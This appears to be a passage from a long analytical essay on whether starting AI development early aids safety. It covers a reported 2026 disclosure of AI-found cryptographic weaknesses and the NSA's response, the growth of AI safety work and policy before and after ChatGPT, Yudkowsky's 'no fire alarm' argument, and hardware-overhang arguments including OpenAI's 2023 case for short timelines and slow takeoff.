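The threat from AI first became public on 30 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on certain kinds of lattice. Two of NIST's first three new standards rest on the mathematics of lattices. Anthropic had already shown the result to outside cryptographers and the US government. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judges that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten systems now in use. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards.

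On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced something else. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. On the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch at once. Its press release, which Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes at length, described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat". These judgements are compatible. As Mosca's inequality shows, a danger that is years away can be urgent today if the data must stay secret for longer than that. (The agencies call today's leading AI models "Super Intelligence", a much looser use of the word than Bostrom's.)

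Whitehouse confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, but he said its timetable was not optional.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect the new NIST standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They also began adding safeguards to stop their models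 from helping people develop new attacks. They moved their target for finishing the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with the critical systems done earlier.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST now plans to retire the old methods sooner. He fears that organisations with little solid information will rush the work and take important systems offline by mistake. Having little time to prepare makes this kind of haste more likely.

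### Studying a threat and building it

Studying what a technology would do is different from building it. Shor warned about quantum computers by reasoning about a machine that nobody had, whereas the 2026 warning came from companies testing AI models they had already built. Outsiders had seen the general danger before those tests. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. The companies' tests identified a particular weakness, which a general warning could not do.

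The second warning, which came from building, was useful largely because an earlier warning, which came from study, had led people to prepare. A defender of the early-start argument could cite the second warning as evidence for the value of building, since it was specific enough for three agencies to issue a public statement and for eight large technology companies to support a faster switch on the same day. But the remedy they recommended already existed because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. If the companies had found the same weaknesses in 2014, NIST would have had no new standards to offer, and the world would have needed about a decade to choose and install some.

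The warning also came late, because the companies made their discoveries in recent months and many organisations need years to replace their encryption. The companies did not build their models to warn anyone, so their tests give no direct evidence about a project launched for that purpose.

The two kinds of research are sometimes hard to tell apart. Shor's result gave governments their strongest reason to fund quantum computers, so it hastened the danger it revealed. Gidney's work to estimate a threat also made it easier to carry out. The difference nearly disappears when researchers look for a mathematical weakness, because whoever finds one has at least part of the attack. Esvelt could read about immunology without bringing mirror bacteria any closer, but a company can't look for flaws in encryption as safely, which is a good reason for it to control who sees the results.

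### Whether the search should stop

Some officials wanted to restrict the search as well as the results. On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Its two unnamed sources said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported the request but was unsure whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The joint statement did not announce a pause.

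According to Geo News, the NSA has also shown the companies draft rules that would require people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry to have a government security clearance, and would let the agency see any significant finding first. It isn't clear whether the rules would be compulsory. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accepts that the government should decide how companies do such work and who sees the results.

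The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Each new result adds to what could be stolen, and the world can't replace its encryption in a few months. If a pause delays an attacker from getting a working method, it increases z while organisations reduce the number of years they still need to replace their encryption.

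*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer cooperation between companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because many able researchers have tried to break it and failed, so less research would leave them less sure which methods are safe. Goldwasser also thinks that nobody can count on a mathematical discovery staying inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in the field, though this doesn't affect the argument.

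The companies cite her in their statement, and their own experience partly supports her second point. Two of them found weaknesses independently, though they do not say whether they found the same ones, so a third group might find some too. Soghoian is blunter: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, and Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead in this field.

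The secrecy also hinders preparation. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep quiet, and one of Reuters' sources said that some foreign researchers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest in deciding what to reveal, since a weakness that endangers American data may help the agency read other countries' messages.

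Goldwasser seems right about this case, if the companies can keep their findings safe. But her reasons don't amount to a general argument against slowing AI. The weaknesses existed before anyone looked for them, and an attacker could find them whether or not the companies searched. Defenders who find them first can also switch to standards that are already available. Superintelligence, by contrast, does not yet exist for an enemy to discover, and if research produces it, people will have no tested replacement to install.

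## How preparation for advanced AI began, before and after ChatGPT

The history of AI is the most direct test of step 4, the claim that large parts of society take a technology seriously only once somebody is making a big effort to build it. DeepMind, a London company, set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI began pursuing the same goal at the end of 2015. A few specialists had started preparing for advanced AI before 2010. Most legislators and most of the public took notice only after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that anyone could talk to.

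### Institutes, a book and a few million dollars

The oldest safety organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a superintelligence there, but turned to the dangers within a few years. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* charts the field's events by year and shows almost none until 2012 or 2013, then a burst from 2015 to 2017.

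Bostrom's book came out just before a burst of activity on AI safety. In January 2015 thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for research on keeping AI reliable and beneficial. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus in 2016, and the Obama administration began to study it. In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975, and agreed on 23 principles. The last is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

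These efforts were very small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) adds up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Nearly all of the 2014 spending was at the two institutes above. The figures for companies are rough guesses based on $300,000 per researcher, and the total excludes related work in mainstream computer science. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers.

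The cause of this early growth is unclear. AI Impacts dates the growth from the book's publication, but Google had bought DeepMind a few months earlier, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012. The founding of the two oldest institutes is easier to interpret, because nobody was making a large attempt to build general AI when they opened.

Lawmakers were also working on AI rules before ChatGPT. In April 2021 the European Commission published its first draft of the EU AI Act. The draft ranked uses of AI by risk. It would have banned a few and put strict duties on others, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and it did not address superintelligence.

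### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no event before AGI arrives would make it socially safe to treat AGI as close. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) introduced the essay with its ending, in which people who wait for a clear sign act too late or not at all.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Each person tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so everyone saw calm faces. Yudkowsky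 thinks a fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

With AI, he expects only ambiguous warning signs. His historical examples are of experts who failed to foresee a breakthrough that was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. A person who does not know how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. Breakthroughs come from whoever knows most, so everyone else is in a worse position to foresee them than Wright or Fermi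 was.

Yudkowsky also doubted that AI experts had thought hard about their forecasts. At one conference he asked a panel, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence he got two tentative answers. One was a score of 80 to 90 percent on a test of common-sense reading, on which the best systems then scored 50 to 60 percent. Within months a new result reached about 70 percent. He also cited a survey in which one group of researchers gave even odds that machines could do every occupation within 121 years, while another gave even odds that they could do every task within 44. One reader objected that the first group had just answered questions about particular jobs, which may have led them to give a later date.

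If Yudkowsky is right, the early-start argument is wrong for a new reason. The earlier cases cast doubt on the word "only" in step 4, since people sometimes prepare without a research effort. Yudkowsky implies that a research effort isn't enough, because all it can produce before the end is more ambiguous evidence for people to argue about.

But his examples are one-sided. He accepts that some experts who said "fifty years" were right, though he doesn't count them. Szilard, working with Fermi in 1939 on the same evidence, was alarmed enough to seek a pact of secrecy. Some people do respond to early signs of danger, and a few of them can be enough to begin preparing.

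### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in February 2019 was something like a rehearsal for releasing dangerous models. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because of possible "malicious applications". It published a much smaller version instead, as an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

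MIT Technology Review describes OpenAI's "staged release" of GPT-2. The company published a version 8 percent of the full size in February, one about a quarter of the size in May, a half-size version in August and the complete model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and several research institutions studied how people might misuse the next version. By November other groups had built larger models, so holding back the full model would have made little difference. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company kept to its schedule because it wanted to give developers of future, more powerful models a complete "test case".

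This was preparation for systems that did not yet exist, and OpenAI was open about that purpose, so Häggström's objection about candour does not apply. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI each followed OpenAI's example and decided not to release a large model of their own. OpenAI also testified in Congress about fake text and video.

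The drill also showed how little time one company can gain by withholding a model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Even two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated it. OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released, and many researchers resented the secrecy. False alarms can make people slower to react to a real one, though this nine-month delay did little harm.

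The GPT-2 release reached researchers and a few legislators. Outside those circles, it is hard to find any effect.

### ChatGPT and the governments

When ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, the model behind it was a fairly modest advance on one that programmers had been able to use for about two years, but now anyone with a web browser could try it. Because the research effort and the capability mostly existed already, the episode helps separate their effects from the effect of a visible product.

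The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52 percent by early August 2023 and has hardly changed since. In June 2026 it was again 52 percent, in a survey of 3,488 people with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

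Several prominent warnings about AI also came between December 2022 and August 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate committee the same month. Pew has no survey from between these events, so its figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. But a 2015 letter from the same institute also had many famous signatories, and no comparable wave of hearings and laws followed it.

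The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), part of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onward. Its preliminary findings were that academics led the discussion while politicians stayed fairly quiet, and that the debate had come to deal more with risk.

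Governments also began to cooperate. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models. At a second summit, in South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. European legislators, who were already revising the AI Act, added duties for makers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The duties began to apply in August 2025.

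Some of this preparation did not last. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report on their most advanced models. A month later, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that 60 countries supported. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name, and the British one replaced it with "security".

Policy changed again on 2 June 2026, when Trump ordered the government to evaluate the cyber capabilities of leading models before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, concludes that capable enough models "force a government response whatever the politics". One order about one danger is weak evidence for such a general rule, though it carries more weight because it came from a president who had spent the previous year removing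 restrictions on AI.

### How much preparation has grown

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 52% (2023) | 52% (2026) |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) | 102 (2025) |
| US state laws on AI passed in the year | Under 10 (2020) | 99 (2024) | 144 to 159 (2025) |
| People working on AI safety | About 400 (2022) | | About 1,100 (2025) |
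| Safety spending, whole field | $6.6 million (2016) | | |
| Safety grants, largest funder only | | $168 million (2024) | Over $1 billion expected (2026) |

The range for state laws in 2025 comes from three counts with different rules. Stanford HAI counts 150, including only laws whose text contains the words "artificial intelligence". *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislative tracker MultiState, counts 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, up from 99 out of 634 in 2024. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 159. He finds that the pace then slowed a little, with 109 laws by July 2026 compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier, and thinks federal pressure on the states may be one reason. A count of laws is also a poor measure of caution, since Stanford's figure includes a Montana law that protects a "right to compute" against government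 restrictions.

The headcounts come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists organisations and estimates each one's full-time staff from its website, LinkedIn page and published work. About 600 of the 1,100 people do technical research, and the rest do policy, advocacy and similar work. The analysis assumes that each organisation has always had its present size, so it overstates the headcounts for early years. One reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, compared with the estimate of about 50.

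Of the roughly 70 technical groups in that list, nine date from 2021 and 14 from 2022. ChatGPT appeared only a month before the end of 2022, so nearly all of these must have started before it. Growth had picked up around 2020, when large language models began to improve quickly. Part of the growth was probably due to a cryptocurrency fortune that briefly funded safety work in 2022, but specialists do seem to have responded to research results about two years before ChatGPT drew the public's attention.

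Spending has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, made grants of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. The head of the programme attributes the urgency to rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI that writes software, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of AI at work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the other main donors, relying partly on guesses from public statements. Its entries add up to somewhat over $500 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting.

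American private investment in AI, by contrast, was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 500 times what the listed donors gave. The comparison is crude, because the investment figure covers every sort of AI business and the donor figure leaves out safety work that companies pay for themselves. But even if the companies had spent ten times as much on safety as the donors, the total would still have been about 2 percent of the investment. The American nanotechnology programme spent about 7 percent of its budget on safety, ethics and education. Government funding for AI testing is also small. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the American institute has about $15 million for fiscal 2026 and thinks it would need $26 million to do even a limited version of its job.

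### Chatbots, jobs and data centres

Most of the political response concerns how AI affects people now. According to Brennen, companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user, were the busiest subject in state legislatures in the first half of 2026, with 14 new laws. States passed another 28 laws on data centres, mainly about electricity bills, water and tax breaks. He names only two states, California and New York, that passed laws in 2025 requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Illinois legislators have since passed a similar bill that also requires yearly outside audits.

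The same is true of parliaments elsewhere. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) measures speeches in 33 of them and finds that AI's share of debate rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. The share of AI debate related to work grew from 18 to 33.8 percent. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

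*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in an October 2026 poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The wish for human control is close to what Bostrom calls the control problem, though respondents may not have had superintelligence in mind. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats call the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Legislatures have also received proposals to slow or ban superintelligence, but few laws in force deal with it.

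Laws about present uses may still help with later dangers. Regulators gain experience from them, and rules on incident reports and whistleblowers would be useful whatever a model can do. But the people who know the technology best mostly work for the companies that sell it. Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13 percent in 2017 and 2018 to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while the share from universities fell from 26 to 15 percent. Drexler made a similar complaint about nanotechnology.

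### Yudkowsky's forecast after nine years

Yudkowsky predicted that any general panic would have nothing to do with how close AGI was, that a Hollywood film would set it off, and that it would focus on "relatively trivial dangers". He was wrong about the trigger, since a real advance in AI drew the public's attention, and funders have since responded to further advances. He was more accurate about the focus, though "trivial" is too dismissive for some of the dangers, such as those of companion chatbots, which American legislators and regulators began to address seriously after a teenager's suicide.

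He also expected the heads of leading laboratories to keep mocking the fear of extinction until the end. Some prominent researchers still mock it, but in 2023 the heads of three leading companies signed a statement that treated the fear as reasonable. After that, politicians and professors could raise the subject with much less risk to their reputations.

His central claim has held up better. He said sceptics were waiting for signs such as a machine that seemed clever in conversation, and he expected them to accept it only when AGI already existed. Such machines are now common, and people still disagree about how near AGI is. Even the head of Coefficient Giving's programme, who thinks transformative AI may come within a few years, calls the forecasts uncertain.

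But people can prepare without the unanimity that Yudkowsky's alarm requires. For mirror bacteria, 38 scientists and a few funders were enough. One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, and suggested training people to respond to a chosen advance in AI. The companies tried to do this in 2024 by promising to choose their own warning signs in advance.

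### Research, products or arguments

Arguments alone led people to found the first institutes, and probably led to much of the growth after Bostrom's book. They attracted dozens of people and a few million dollars. The arguments mattered more later, because the organisations behind both 2023 letters existed before ChatGPT and had their proposals ready, as Drexler had advised in 1986.

Research results persuaded a larger group, the few hundred specialists who joined the field before the end of 2022. This gives some support to step 4, but that step is about large parts of society, which took little notice of DeepMind for 12 years or of OpenAI for seven. Both companies were well funded and stated their goal openly, so secrecy can't explain the delay, although it can for the atomic bomb.

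The timing best fits the view that a visible product prompted preparation. ChatGPT came out of a large research effort and would not have existed without it, as a defender of the early-start argument can point out. But if preparation starts with a striking product, the time to prepare is the gap between that product and superintelligence. As with assemblers, starting research earlier gives more time only if it also widens that gap, and the seven steps give no reason to expect that.

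Developers could try to widen the gap by releasing crude systems early, and OpenAI has made gradual release part of its case for building early. But investors and rivals see these releases too, and ChatGPT set off a commercial race as well as the hearings and summits. The number of technical safety researchers grew 21 percent a year, according to the 2025 staff estimates. A reader who compared that figure with other data put growth among the people who make AI more capable at 30 to 40 percent. At those rates, they outnumber the safety researchers by a wider margin every year.

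## OpenAI's case for building early while computing power is scarce

According to step 5 of the early-start argument, research that begins early goes slowly because its tools are poor. For AI the most important tool is the computer chip, and in February 2023 OpenAI used the scarcity of chips to argue that general AI would be safer if it came soon. Drexler had hoped for many years of slow research before the technology worked at all, whereas OpenAI hoped for a slow takeoff, which begins only once AI has reached roughly human level. An early start could bring slow research without a slow takeoff, or a slow takeoff without slow research.

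### How an overhang arises

A hardware overhang, which some writers call a compute overhang, arises if chips keep improving for decades while nobody works out how to write a program with human-level intelligence. When someone finally does, the world will own far more computing power than the program needs. We can measure the surplus as

overhang = H / N,

where H is the computing power that the program's makers can get and N is the amount that one human-level copy needs. If the ratio is about one, they have a single AI that works about as fast as a person. If it is a million, they can run a million copies, or fewer copies at higher speeds. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes how AIs could then quickly outnumber people, and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

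Bostrom concluded that faster progress in hardware is probably bad. Katja Grace, who led the reading group on his book, lists his reasons in *Superintelligence 27*. More hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it by brute force, with less understanding. It also makes takeoff faster, which leaves less time to respond and makes it harder to limit how much hardware an AI can reach. It helps small projects, which are less likely to care about safety, compete with large ones. The one advantage he saw in a faster takeoff was a higher chance that a single power would end up in charge of the world.

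An overhang is a ratio, so people can keep it small by slowing hardware progress or by writing the software sooner. Bostrom's reasons support the first approach, but several other writers have argued for the second.

### Which ingredient comes last

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in 2009 about brain emulation, the simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. Emulation requires fast computers, detailed brain scans and good models of how brain cells behave. If the computers come last, emulations will appear gradually, slow and expensive at first, and people will have warning. If the cell models come last, there may already be enough computers to run huge numbers of emulations, and the change could be abrupt. Working on cell models early makes an abrupt change less likely.

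Shulman and Sandberg (2010) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They began with a common forecast that computers as powerful as the brain would soon be cheap, that the software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. The software is the weak point of this forecast. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their talk, Sandberg (2010) noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, in which case 10,000 researchers could not do in one year what 1,000 do in ten.

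If the software is easy, someone will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford the hardware, on roughly the largest computer of the day. They will have little spare computing power for more copies, so takeoff can go only about as fast as the supply of hardware grows. If the software is hard, the available hardware will far exceed what it needs by the time anyone writes it, and takeoff could be very sharp. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. He considered removing the software obstacles early, which he expected to be very hard, and speeding up brain emulation instead. He also mentioned deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, but asked who would want to do that.

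Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI in a project called OpenCog, made the case for an early start most directly. Around the end of 2011, he and a co-author wrote that the same ideas would produce slower progress then than ten years later, because computers and programming tools kept improving. They wanted serious work on general AI to begin while it was in no danger of outpacing work on its ethics. Otherwise, people who cared little about ethics could later rush ahead with much better tools. Their argument matches step 5 almost word for word, and they were already doing the work they recommended. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) also argued for speed because advanced AI might prevent more disasters than it causes.

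*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) raises a difficulty for all these arguments. The paper simulated 100,000 possible histories of brain emulation. Each history used random dates for sufficient hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and emulation arrived on the latest of the three. Sandberg then calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run on that date. When hardware came last, the number was always between a thousandth and one, because hardware had only just become cheap enough for the first project to run a single emulation on a budget of between a million and a billion dollars. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the number could be in the billions or far higher.

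So far this agrees with Hanson. But in Sandberg's model, arrival tended to be later when hardware came last. When arrival was early, hardware was more often already plentiful and the science caught up quickly. Sandberg attributes this partly to his assumption that serious scanning research would start within 30 years, and he warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses. Still, the model shows that an early arrival doesn't guarantee a small overhang. Starting early helps if it means the software is ready while hardware is still the limit.

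### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* under Sam Altman's name three months after it released ChatGPT. Altman wrote that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do grievous harm to the world, and that the company would act as if the risks were existential. He did not think it was possible or desirable to stop development forever.

*Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion, reprints the statement in which Altman discusses timing. AGI may come soon or late, and takeoff may be slow or fast. Altman wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

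1. If AGI comes soon, the groups building it will probably find it easier to coordinate.
2. If it comes soon, the overhang will be smaller, so takeoff will probably be slower.
3. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and gives society more time to adapt.
4. An early AGI followed by a slow takeoff is therefore the safest of the four combinations.

Altman did not explain the first step in detail, but he said elsewhere in the statement that AGI seemed to need huge amounts of computing power, so the world would know who was working on it. A reader in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that after a ten-year halt, computers might have improved so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Many more groups could then build it, and any agreement would have to cover them all.

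Altman also wanted OpenAI to release a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people and governments could get used to them and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". He thought the company's best safety work had come from using its most capable models. He suggested independent audits and, at some point, an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Developers might also have to slow down together at critical moments. OpenAI would change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by speeding up an unsafe race.

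The case for building early is that it trades time before AGI for a longer takeoff. Suppose AGI could come in 2030 with a three-year takeoff, or in 2040 with a one-year takeoff. The early route gives up ten years before AGI and gains two years of takeoff, so it is better only if a year of takeoff is worth more than five earlier years. That might be true for technical safety research, since researchers need capable models to experiment on and could also use them as assistants. It probably isn't true for treaties, which take a long time to negotiate. If takeoff would last a year on either route, the early one gives up ten years without making takeoff any longer.

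Altman expected the last stages of takeoff to go "pretty quickly" even if the first were slow. The extra time might therefore come mostly at the beginning, when systems are less like the ones people most need to understand.

Another forum reader pointed out that "ten years to AGI" can mean either that researchers work steadily for ten years or that they stop for ten years and then finish almost at once. Only the halt leaves a large surplus of hardware, so OpenAI's argument is stronger against stopping and restarting than against working steadily at a slower pace.

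### A four-year delay at two rates of growth

The size of the overhang also depends on what chip makers do during a delay. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. If AI developers stopped for four years and sales kept growing at this rate, the chips sold each quarter would have 2.5⁴, or about 39, times as much computing power when developers started again.

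But much of that growth comes from demand for AI. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that the performance of graphics chips per dollar had grown roughly 1.3-fold a year, doubling about every two and a half years. If a halt in AI removed the extra demand and the supply of computing power grew only 1.3-fold a year, it would less than triple in four years.

| Length of delay | Hardware grows 2.5-fold a year | Hardware grows 1.3-fold a year |
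|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 years | 39 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 years | 1,526 times | 8.2 times |

The true figure would probably lie between the two columns. If a halt covered only the most advanced models, hundreds of millions of people would still use the existing ones, and their demand would keep chip factories busy. A halt to all AI work would reduce chip demand much more, but governments seem less likely to agree to one.

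By the same numbers, if an early start on research sets off a boom and hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, there will be about 9,500 times as much of it after ten years. Without the boom, 20 years of growth at the lower rate would multiply it by only 190. In this example, AGI comes ten years sooner with the boom, yet there is 50 times as much hardware when it arrives as there would be without the boom. OpenAI's second step assumes that an earlier date means less hardware. That is true if chips improve at the same pace regardless of AI, but it may be false if money from AI funds their improvement. The Manhattan Project similarly created its own supply of fissile material.

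Software can add to the overhang too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need roughly a sixth as much computing power each year for the same result. A rule that banned only the largest training runs would let researchers keep improving their algorithms. Four years at the full rate would make the algorithms about 1,300 times as efficient, although progress would probably slow if researchers could not test their ideas on large models. Halting research as well would leave a much smaller overhang.

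### Looking for overhangs in practice

Chess provides one measurement. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by hippke, found that the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 1994 personal computer processor. People could therefore buy hardware capable of world-champion chess three years before the match, but nobody knew how to write the program. hippke estimates the gain from better algorithms at about a hundredfold in computing power, or ten years.

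Yet chess programs never jumped from mediocre to unbeatable. Programmers found improvements a few at a time and used each one right away, so the overhang shrank gradually. An overhang is dangerous when progress depends on a single missing idea, as Shulman and Sandberg feared. One of Altman's readers had the impression that many people think such jumps in algorithms are unlikely, but did not consider that assumption certain.

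In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, searched the history of other technologies for cases in which a technology stopped advancing while its inputs kept improving, then caught up in a jump when work resumed. He found no clear example. This weakens the claim that a pause must lead to a dangerous leap, but few of those technologies resemble software. A shipyard that resumes work after ten years still has to build each ship, whereas the owner of an AI program can copy it onto every spare machine within hours.

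Two months before OpenAI's statement, Grace wrote in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that she suspected people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as overwhelming, so that a temporary delay seems worthless. The argument from overhang is open to the same criticism. A pause would probably leave some surplus hardware, but a threefold surplus is a much weaker reason against pausing than a 39-fold one.

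The record since 2023 doesn't fit the picture of an AI that barely runs on the best available machines. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for computing in September 2026. If its chips perform 400 billion useful operations a second for each watt, it could do 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

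One of Altman's readers raised this possibility in 2023, arguing that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have used nearly as much hardware as they could, so the overhang would be large. Kaplan's figures suggest that this was a good objection, because there is plenty of room to scale up a new method even though companies have been building as fast as they can.

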